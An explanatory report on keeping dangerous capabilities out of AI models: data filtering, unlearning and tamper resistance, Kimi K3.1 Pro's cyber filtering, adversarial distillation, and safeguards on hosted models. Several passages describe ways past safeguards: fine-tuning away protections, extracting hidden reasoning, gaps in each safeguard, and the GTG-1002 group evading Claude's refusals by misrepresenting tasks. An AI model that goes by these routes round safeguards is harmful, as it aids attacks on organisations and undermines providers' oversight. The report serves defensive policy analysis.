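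The need for expensive chips also declines over time. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the general performance of frontier models within a year. If that holds for cyber capabilities, which Epoch AI did not test separately, a model comparable to Mythos Preview could run on a gaming computer by about April 2027.

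## Removing dangerous knowledge before release

Some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model before release, because anyone who has the model's weights can easily train away its refusals. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, erase dangerous knowledge from a trained model, or train the model so that it is harder to change later. Any of these methods would also limit what a thief could get from a stolen copy.

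None of these methods removes dangerous knowledge permanently. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. The realistic aim is to make this so slow or expensive that most attackers give up.

### Filtering the training data

Models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, and that knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. Filtering the pretraining data keeps dangerous material out from the start. But the data for a modern model includes at least hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for people to read, and very few of them are dangerous.

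Suppose a collection has 500 million documents, of which 500,000 are dangerous. A filter that catches 95% of the dangerous documents and wrongly flags 8% of the others would discard about 40 million harmless documents and still leave 25,000 dangerous ones. These figures are invented, but any developer faces the same trade-off, because a stricter filter misses fewer dangerous documents but discards more harmless ones.

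Filtering in two stages can reduce the waste. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) describes a pipeline for biology built by researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford. The pipeline first searches each document for terms from a list associated with biological threats. It keeps documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining data, without further checks. A small language model trained on expert-labelled examples can then classify the rest, separating the dangerous topics from ordinary biology.

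The second stage used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model. The word list was crude. It flagged 9.4% of documents in the data for the last phase of training, and the small model cleared nearly half of them.

The larger drawback is the risk of failure. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that a filter missed too much, and might then have to start again. Errors are also more likely in some kinds of data than others. For example, a filter that uses a list of English terms would miss the same material in Korean.

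### Unlearning and tamper resistance

Unlearning starts with a model that already has the knowledge, so it doesn't require another pretraining run. One of the strongest methods is circuit breaking. It changes the model's activations, the numbers that pass between the layers of the network while it processes text. If a stands for the original activations and a′ for the new ones, training pushes the model towards two goals:

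on dangerous text: cos(a, a′) = 0

on harmless text: a′ = a

The first condition makes the new activations point in a direction unrelated to the old ones, which scrambles the information that later layers receive. The second condition keeps the model working normally on everything else.

But the knowledge may still be in the weights, as with trained refusals. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, found that a little fine-tuning can revive capabilities that earlier fine-tuning seemed to have removed.

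Tamper-resistant training tries to prevent this by simulating the attack while the developer still controls the model. In latent adversarial training, an algorithm alters the model's activations to draw out the unwanted behaviour, and the developer trains the model to resist these changes. A method by Tamirisa and colleagues simulates changes to the weights instead. O'Brien and colleagues left this method out of their experiments because it required a lot of compute and was delicate. In earlier tests by other researchers, it had offered limited resistance to fine-tuning and had damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities.

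Durability tests usually count fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of examples. Before *Deep Ignorance*, attackers in published tests could consistently undo tamper-resistant methods within several hundred steps, and sometimes within a few dozen.

### The *Deep Ignorance* experiments

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They kept the design and amount of training the same but varied how they filtered the training data, so they could attribute differences in the models' knowledge to the filtering.

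They measured that knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of facts related to biological threats but harmless in themselves. Each question has four options, so guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also used a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which the model rated each answer separately so it couldn't compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version.

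The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as the best post-training methods withstood. Filtering did not noticeably lower scores on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense. Those tests covered abilities outside biology, so a medical researcher might still notice a loss.

| Test | Filtered models | Models with circuit breaking |
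|---|---|---|
| Example questions and answers in the prompt | More resistant than the unfiltered model | More resistant than the filtered models |
| Disturbed activations | More resistant when rating answers separately | More resistant on multiple choice |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | Knowledge stayed low | Protection soon failed |
| Fine-tuning on text about biological threats | Resisted up to 10,000 steps | Protection failed much sooner |
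| A passage containing the answer | Used the passage | Resisted |
| Fine-tuning and a passage together | Failed | Failed |

Honest users routinely fine-tune models on unrelated text, so a company that adapted a circuit-broken model to its own documents could remove the protection without meaning to. Filtering does not have this weakness. Combining filtering with circuit breaking made the models more resistant to example questions and disturbed activations than either method alone.

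The researchers also tried to teach the models false biology, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than gaps in knowledge are to fill. This often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect the invented documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit patterns in the test.

An attack of ten thousand steps is large for published research but small for a serious attacker. Each attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost about $100 at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour. The attacker OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss had at least $1 million for computing. The experiments show that filtering can stop a quick, cheap attempt to restore the knowledge, but they don't show how much a determined group would have to spend.

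The models were also far from dangerous. The researchers trained the unfiltered version only until it scored 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test, which measures factual knowledge, not the ability to plan or troubleshoot laboratory work. Filtering might work just as well in a model that could do those things, but these experiments can't show that.

### Supplying the missing knowledge

A model trained on filtered data can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by writing 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asking them with and without the summary that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the summary. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the summary this way, because it interferes with the processing of the topic wherever the information comes from, but it failed once an attacker also fine-tuned the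 model.

How much this matters depends on what the user could do alone. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can find the information, the model probably adds little, because a person could use the same tool without it. This argument is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a beginner who has found twenty specialist papers and can't understand them, because explaining and combining difficult texts is one of the things language models do best. When OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss, access to a web browser was one of the main sources of improvement in biology.

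The same limitation could be useful for a hosted model. A provider could filter sensitive biology out of the weights and keep it in a separate database that only trusted users' sessions can search. A vaccine laboratory would then get full answers without the sensitive material being exposed to anyone who stole only the weights.

### Evidence from other models

Chen and colleagues (2025) also found that filtering significantly reduced knowledge of risky biology, according to a March 2026 review by Casper and colleagues. Lee and colleagues (2025) suppressed capabilities by distilling models on filtered data, but their largest model had 500 million weights and they tested at most 500 steps of fine-tuning. Nobody appears to have repeated the *Deep Ignorance* experiments on a model of frontier size.

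Not all results support filtering. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI tested gpt-oss and found that its filtering was ineffective. Filtering has also proved less durable in some models trained on biological sequences instead of ordinary text.

These results are hard to reconcile because developers publish so little about their filters. O'Brien and colleagues found several companies that mentioned filtering harmful material, but none had explained precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. When a filter fails, the published descriptions don't contain enough detail to tell whether it was too narrow or whether the model learned the same facts from documents that looked harmless.

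Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering is more durable when it removes a whole scientific or engineering field than when it removes a niche topic. Filtering also does little to prevent simple tendencies, such as using toxic language or answering harmful requests. An attacker needs only a few examples to teach a model to answer harmful requests, but would need a lot of text to teach it virology.

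### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro appears to be the first large commercial model whose developer has reported how much filtering reduced a dangerous skill. Moonshot launched it as a hosted model on 23 October 2026. The Indian Express reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the training data and reinforcement learning tasks but tried to preserve general coding skills. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

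In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a commentary on the launch announcement, Maier (2026) explains that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily as Moonshot increased post-training, though the company had not set out to train this ability. Moonshot traced the rise to security tasks in the reinforcement learning and security content in mid-training, an intermediate phase after the main pretraining. It removed the material from both, then compared the resulting model with a version trained with the material left in.

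The comparison used an unpublished internal test of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run arbitrary code. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version 81.0%. Nobody outside Moonshot has verified either figure.

Moonshot also published its scores for other models and its own results on the public ExploitBench test. The table combines figures from Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) and IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

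| Model | Moonshot's internal test | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered | 90.5% | Not given |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | Not given |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 74.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 54.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | Not given |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Not given | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not given | 91.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 100% |

The internal test may be too small to measure the effect of filtering. All five scores are rounded multiples of 1/21, which suggests that the test had 21 tasks. If so, the unfiltered version solved 19 and the released version solved 17, and a difference of two tasks could easily be due to chance. A larger test might show a bigger effect or none.

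Even if the difference is real, the released model is still good at cyberattacks. Its score is more than twice that of Kimi K3, which UK and US government testers had judged able to attack small, weakly defended networks. It scored 74.7% on ExploitBench, close to the 76.2% that the leading US models averaged in those testers' July assessment, although Moonshot ran the newer test itself.

The filtering also does little to delay an attacker who can choose between models. Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been the strongest open-weight model on Moonshot's internal test without the filtering, but the filtered model scores below DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which is also open-weight. An attacker could download DeepSeek's model instead, so Moonshot's filtering would delay attackers longer if other developers did the same.

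Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, as promised, under a licence that permits fine-tuning, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. By early November, nobody appeared to have published a test of whether fine-tuning restores the lost skill. Outsiders would find this hard to test because they lack the internal test and the unfiltered version for comparison. They could still measure how much security training raises the released model's score on a public test.

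The skill may come back. O'Brien and colleagues kept the material out of their models from the start of training, but Moonshot began with the existing Kimi K3 and removed material only from later phases, so anything K3 had already learned about security was probably still in the weights. However, OpenAI gained little when it gave gpt-oss extra cyber training, so an attacker might spend a lot to recover a few points.

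The model's size will stop many people from trying. According to IT之家, its 2.8 trillion weights take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, or 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each. Just holding the weights would require at least 56 chips with 100 gigabytes of memory each, or at least 14 at the smaller size, and training needs more memory than running the model.

### Why facts are easier to remove than skills

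A model usually can't work out an experiment's result from unrelated text, so if a filter removes every document that reports the result, the model probably won't know it. Some of the biological knowledge that worries developers is like this. It is also specialised, and most users never need it, so a developer can remove it without making the product much worse.

Exploiting a software flaw depends more on general skills. The attacker has to read unfamiliar code, understand how the program uses memory, notice a mistake, and keep trying until something works. Programmers do much the same when they fix bugs, and customers pay for models that are good at it. Moonshot's figures fit this explanation. The unfiltered version scored 57 points above Kimi K3 on the internal test, and removing the security material lowered that lead by less than 10 points. Most of the improvement seems to have come from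 training that Moonshot wanted to keep.

Removing more hacking knowledge would also hurt defenders, who need to find flaws before they can fix them. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations inspect their own software, especially old systems that rarely get a security review. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive hacking from defensive security as an open question for data filtering.

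Facts and skills are hard to separate in biology too. Troubleshooting a failed experiment takes reasoning as well as knowledge, and a model that reasons well may fill some gaps in its knowledge from ordinary textbooks. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models can infer general knowledge from information scattered across their training data. They also say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need more extensive filtering. A filter that kept dangerous knowledge out of a model with 6.9 billion weights might therefore fail for one 400 times larger, even with the same training data.

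## Copying capabilities from a model's outputs

Even when a developer keeps its model's weights private, another developer can train a model on the answers it gives customers. This is called distillation, and the two models are known as the teacher and the student. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, calls unauthorised distillation a strategic vulnerability for the United States because it bypasses companies' defences against weight theft.

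### How a student learns from a teacher

Suppose a company wants its model to be better at finding mistakes in code. It gives a stronger model thousands of programs to check, discards the wrong answers, and fine-tunes its own model on the rest.

At each point in a saved answer, the student assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training raises the probability of the token the teacher chose. For an answer of n tokens, the algorithm tries to reduce

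L = −(1/n) × [ln q₁ + ln q₂ + … + ln qₙ]

where qᵢ is the probability that the student gave to the teacher's i-th token, after seeing the request and the tokens before it. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2, that token adds about 1.6 to the total inside the average. Once training has raised the probability to 0.8, it adds only about 0.2.

A company that distils its own model can learn more from each token, because it can see the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gave one word a probability of 60% and another 35%, the saved text shows only the word it chose, but the company can train the student to match both probabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) notes that outsiders often have only the outputs, so they probably need more examples to get the same benefit.

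Besides providing answers, the teacher can grade the student's attempts, and the student's developer can use those grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. This saves the developer from paying experts to judge each attempt.

### Why reasoning traces are valuable

The steps that a reasoning model writes out before it answers are called its reasoning trace or chain of thought. The final answer to a hard problem may be a single number, and a student model can learn little from that about how to solve the next problem. The trace includes the approaches that the teacher model tried and abandoned, and its corrections. Most providers of hosted models show customers only a summary of the trace.

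In January 2025, DeepSeek distilled its own R1 model. According to the newsletter The Sequence, the company generated about 800,000 worked solutions, filtered them for correctness and readability, and fine-tuned six existing open-weight models on them, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights. This training alone, with no reinforcement learning, made the 32-billion-weight model much better at competition mathematics and led a smaller one to check its own work.

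Good traces don't have to come from a very strong model. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) describes a teacher model with 7 billion weights that receives each problem with its solution and writes an explanation. The researchers rewarded the teacher according to how well a student model then understood the solution. On competition and graduate-level problems, students trained on these explanations did better than students trained with existing methods that rely on traces from vastly larger models. But the method requires problems with known solutions, which are scarcer for the hardest tasks.

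### Why the safeguards stay behind

A student model trained elsewhere lacks the filters, account checks and monitoring on the provider's servers. It could learn the teacher's refusals only if its training data included them, and someone collecting solutions to coding problems has no reason to include any. The Frontier Model Forum warns that distilled models can keep strong coding abilities while gaining little or no benefit from the teacher's safety training.

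An experiment by the AI company CTGT fits this explanation. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, used DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher. On 76 pairs of questions, it scored 45 points higher for censorship on topics sensitive in China than on matched topics. The students became better at financial reasoning, an unrelated skill, but were no more censored than the American model they started from. Political censorship differs from refusing to help with weapons, but both are trained behaviours.

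The student's developer can still add its own safeguards, as Moonshot did when it removed cyber material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. But the teacher's provider has no control over whether the developer does so, or over what happens if the student's weights are later published.

The teacher's refusals also protect some capabilities better than others. A teacher that refuses to discuss dangerous pathogens produces no text on them for a student to copy. Cyber skills are harder to withhold, because a model that helps customers write and defend software demonstrates many of the skills an attacker needs. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* makes this point about harmless coding and security answers. Distillation is therefore probably a shorter route to cyber capabilities than to biological ones, although a student could pick up scientific reasoning useful in a laboratory.

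### Ordinary and adversarial distillation

Most distillation is uncontroversial. Developers distil their largest models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and some open-weight licences let anyone do the same. Adversarial distillation often breaks a provider's terms, which forbid customers from using the outputs to train competing models.

Fortune (2026) reports disagreement about where illicit distillation ends and normal industry practice begins. American companies have also trained models on competitors' outputs. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had done this with OpenAI's outputs. Distillation is called "adversarial" when it is done without permission, even if the motive is purely commercial. The danger comes from what the student model can do and who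 can use it.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, according to the law and policy journal Just Security. On 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026).

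| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main capabilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tools, coding and computer vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning and grading |

Anthropic attributed the campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic described this evidence but did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution.

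The US government made the same accusation in April. In a White House memo, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, alleged coordinated campaigns that used tens of thousands of accounts, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. In July, the administration accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's technology to build Kimi K3.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) made the broadest accusation on 8 September in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai took billions of tokens from American models over millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is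 the core of the companies' development strategy.

Later that month, Anthropic reported that Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot's customers to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. According to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, Anthropic said that Moonshot presented Claude's answers as Kimi's and later used them for training. Anthropic also accused DeepSeek and the electronics company Xiaomi of distillation.

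On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described attempts to obtain its models' hidden reasoning. The attempts began on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, when more than 4,000 users made 16,000 such requests. OpenAI linked over 15,000 users to related activity and stopped it by 28 July, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI attributed a core group to people associated with Moonshot but did not know whether everyone involved belonged to one operation. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* points out that OpenAI did not say how often the attempts succeeded, which models they targeted or how many users were linked to Moonshot.

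In July, Moonshot denied creating Kimi K3 through distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models. The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026) reports that the Chinese government also rejected the July accusation and said the country's AI industry had progressed independently. After the agencies' advisory, China's commerce ministry said that such accusations had no factual or legal basis and threatened countermeasures. Public replies from the other accused companies are harder to find.

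Some independent researchers were also sceptical. They pointed to the lack of evidence behind the July claims, and some highlighted Kimi K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Anthropic and OpenAI have since published more detail, but both compete with the companies they accuse.

### Do the dates fit?

The advisory states that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed.

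| Teacher named in the advisory | Released | Before the first V3 and R1? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No |

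The table leaves out "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which do not exactly match any OpenAI product name. The agencies may have meant later versions of the two DeepSeek models, which DeepSeek kept updating under the same names during 2025. But that would not explain the last three teachers in the table, which came out after mid-2025, when the distillation had supposedly ended.

These errors do not rule out that DeepSeek distilled other companies' models. It could have distilled the newer models for its later versions and GPT-4 or GPT-4o for the first ones. But the errors weaken the agencies' claim that DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million training cost is misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. That figure is for the original V3, and at most a few of the listed teacher models could have contributed to that model.

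The claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5 is at least possible. Anthropic published its safety report on Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Five weeks is enough time to collect Fable 5's answers and fine-tune a model on them, but probably too little for them to have played much part in pretraining.

OpenAI's dates fit Kimi K3 less well. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* raises the possibility that the July campaign helped train the model, but the campaign peaked more than a week after the model's launch. Reasoning collected at the peak could only have gone into an update or a later model. The advisory also lists gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's teacher models, although it belongs to the open-weight family that Wallace and colleagues tested. Anyone may download that model, so using it is hard to compare with using fraudulent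 accounts.

### OpenAI's study of cyber skills

On 20 November 2026, OpenAI described an internal experiment on whether a teacher model's hidden reasoning helps a student model learn cyber skills. The teacher worked on coding and defensive security tasks. OpenAI then trained copies of the same pretrained student on two versions of that work. One version contained the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that customers normally see. The other contained the teacher's exact reasoning traces.

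After supervised fine-tuning, the student with the exact traces usually did better on cybersecurity tests. OpenAI then trained both students with reinforcement learning. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that the student with the exact traces then stayed ahead only when answering with the largest amount of computation tested, and that the other student did better with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* similarly describes an advantage that remained when more computation was used.

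The condition matters because a competent developer would normally follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. One possible explanation is that exact traces teach a student to reason at length, which helps only if it has enough computation to finish. An attacker looking for one valuable software flaw may be willing to pay for that computation, so the advantage could still be dangerous.

OpenAI concludes that hiding the teacher model's reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. But both student models in its comparison learned from the teacher, so the comparison measures only what the reasoning traces added to the visible outputs. If the visible outputs already transfer most of the skill, hiding the reasoning will make little difference.

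### The barriers and their cost to honest users

Providers first try to keep reasoning traces hidden. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for them and uses filters to catch leaks. In its internal tests, automated attackers based on six models tried to recover the reasoning. Their average success rate for reasoning from an earlier request was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rates were 22.9% and 0.9%.

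If these rates applied independently to every attempt, collecting 800,000 traces, the number DeepSeek used in 2025, would take about 1.5 million attempts at 54.0% and 400 million at 0.2%. But an attacker who finds a method that the tests did not include could need far fewer attempts. In August, the security company Xint found a way to recover hidden reasoning that OpenAI's earlier fixes had not covered. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 23 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*. Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have verified the new figures.

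Hiding a model's reasoning has a downside for customers. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O’Shei (2026) argues that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need them to see when an automated process is going wrong. He concedes that reasoning traces aren't always reliable, but says they often give the first warning, so a developer without them may notice a destructive action too late. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, OpenAI's newest models also discard reasoning when someone edits an earlier message in the conversation. This affects even developers who have an honest reason to edit the history.

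Providers also look for suspicious accounts. The agencies suggest watching for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits and single subscriptions that use as much as a large business. OpenAI has acted against more accounts since the summer, and the number per week this year has ranged from thousands to tens of thousands. Bans alone may not achieve much, because the people behind these campaigns replace the banned accounts. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

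Detection is difficult because honest customers do similar things. A university might ask a model to grade thousands of essays, and a software company might run it day and night. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider has 10 million accounts, 20,000 of them fraudulent, and a detector that catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It would catch 18,000 fraudulent accounts and flag nearly 50,000 honest ones, so the provider would need further checks before banning anyone. Anthropic has tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, which also adds paperwork for honest users in those groups.

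A provider can instead make the outputs less useful for training, and the agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. The options in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) include limiting the depth of reasoning, varying the style and silently switching the user to a weaker model. Distillers may notice, since the agencies say the accused companies already check the quality of what they collect. An honest customer flagged by mistake is less likely to check, and would keep paying for worse answers without knowing why. The secrecy could do real harm if that customer were using the model to look for flaws in a hospital's software.

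All these measures work better when companies share information, because a distiller blocked by one provider can move to another or reach the same model through a cloud company. OpenAI and Anthropic both share technical signs of distillation with other AI companies. One provider's mistake could then cut customers off from several services at once, so there needs to be a way to correct shared warnings.

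### How much capability really moves

Collecting the outputs costs little compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to develop a leading model. If each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported contained 2,000 tokens, they would cost $640,000 at an assumed price of $20 per million tokens. But the student's developer still needs a strong base model, chips, engineers and its own post-training. The Frontier Model Forum says the result depends partly on how many outputs the developer can collect and how much computing power it has. Anthropic argues that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips.

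The volumes also differ too much to draw one conclusion about all the accused companies. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek are less than a fifth of the number of solutions DeepSeek generated from its own R1. Those exchanges could have improved particular skills but are unlikely to explain a whole frontier model. The 13 million attributed to MiniMax could have contributed much more. Neither figure includes what the companies may have taken from other providers.

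Training on another model's outputs can make a student model worse. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, found that such training often lowered scores on unrelated tests, apparently because the student adopted an unfamiliar style of reasoning. A little further training in the student's original style reversed most of the loss. A skilled developer can therefore fix the problem, but an amateur might not notice it.

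To measure what the teacher contributed, a researcher would have to train the same student with and without the teacher's outputs, with equal effort on both. In CTGT's finance experiment, a student trained on its own model's outputs scored as well as one trained on the stronger Chinese model's outputs, so the stronger teacher added nothing measurable. This result comes from one company in one field, and it may not hold for tasks the student can't yet do at all. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for Kimi K3 or any other model in the accusations.

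Without it, the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development goes beyond the public evidence. A more cautious reading is that distillation saves capable developers some time and money on post-training, particularly in coding and reasoning. These developers already have most of what they need, so even a modest saving could help them release their next model sooner.

A small group without chips or engineers gains much less from distilling a frontier model itself. It could fine-tune a small open-weight model on saved answers, but would usually do better to download the best open-weight model available. Several of the companies accused of distillation publish their weights, so if distillation speeds up their releases, people who have never collected any outputs also get those models sooner.

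## Access to hosted and restricted models

The best hosted models are usually several months ahead of anything people can download, so someone who wants their abilities sooner has to use them on the provider's servers. The user needs only a working login, not weights, chips or engineers. But the provider can see the requests, refuse them and cut off the user's access.

### Ways to get access

The simplest way to access a hosted model is through an ordinary account, and using even a very capable model costs little. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists prices for approved organisations of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model. At those prices, a job in which the model read two million tokens of source code and wrote 200,000 tokens would cost $75.

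Some providers also sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a private version of the model on them and hosts it. The provider can inspect the examples and keep its filters on. But a few harmful examples can undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests, so a provider that misses them has to rely on its other safeguards.

Other people get access because of their work. Approved organisations could reach Mythos Preview through the cloud services of Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Contractors grade answers and test models, sometimes with safeguards off. The Next Web reported that Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats without its bioweapon filters. Independent oversight also gives more people access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has agreed to give four outside assessors some of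 the resources its own researchers use, including model checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems.

Employees with access to a less restricted internal version could simply ask it for help, and would leave no trace outside the company.

Attackers can also use someone else's login. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In some of them, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole companies' API keys, the passwords that programs use to send requests to an AI service. One attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks in attacks that included breaking into a French retail chain. Requests sent with a stolen key seem to come from the customer who pays for them, so checking that customer's identity more carefully would not have helped.

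### What each safeguard can miss

Providers use several safeguards together because each has gaps.

| Safeguard | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Training teaches the model to decline harmful requests | A harmful request that seems to have a legitimate purpose |
| Filters | Separate models check requests and answers, and block dangerous ones | A harmful project whose individual steps look ordinary |
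| Account checks | The provider confirms who the customer is | Stolen logins and dishonest customers with genuine papers |
| Monitoring | Software and staff look for patterns across many requests | Short projects, and records the provider does not keep |
| Bans | The provider closes the account and may tell the police | People who have another account |
| Identity-based access | Only vetted users get the most capable version or looser filters | Anyone who borrows a vetted user's access |

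Long projects are easier to catch than short ones. Suppose each harmful request has an independent 5% chance of raising an alarm. A project that needs 100 such requests would set off at least one alarm about 99% of the time, while one that needs three would do so about 14% of the time.

Stricter filters also block more honest work, especially in cybersecurity. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, said the company was being deliberately conservative and that the filters might divert some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). According to the software security company Cycode, Anthropic tries to limit this by dividing blocked cyber work into two categories. It blocks activities with little or no defensive purpose, such as writing ransomware, for everyone.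 It lets vetted users do work that both attackers and defenders do, such as exploiting a vulnerability to test a system.

Monitoring can conflict with customers' privacy. Some businesses pay for a service that keeps no record of their requests, so investigators have nothing to search when they learn about a new kind of misuse. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* therefore required vetted security users to let the company keep their data. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic introduced a system for businesses that combines automated monitoring with zero data retention. Automated checks can flag a request as it is processed, but investigators still can't review past requests that weren't stored.

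### GTG-1002

The best-known failure of these safeguards is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and described that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

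The group got past Claude's refusals by misrepresenting the purpose of the work, and each task looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because of its length and intensity. It then investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities.

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work on its own. It bases this estimate on the volume, speed and pattern of the requests, which peaked at several operations a second. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to an attack. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

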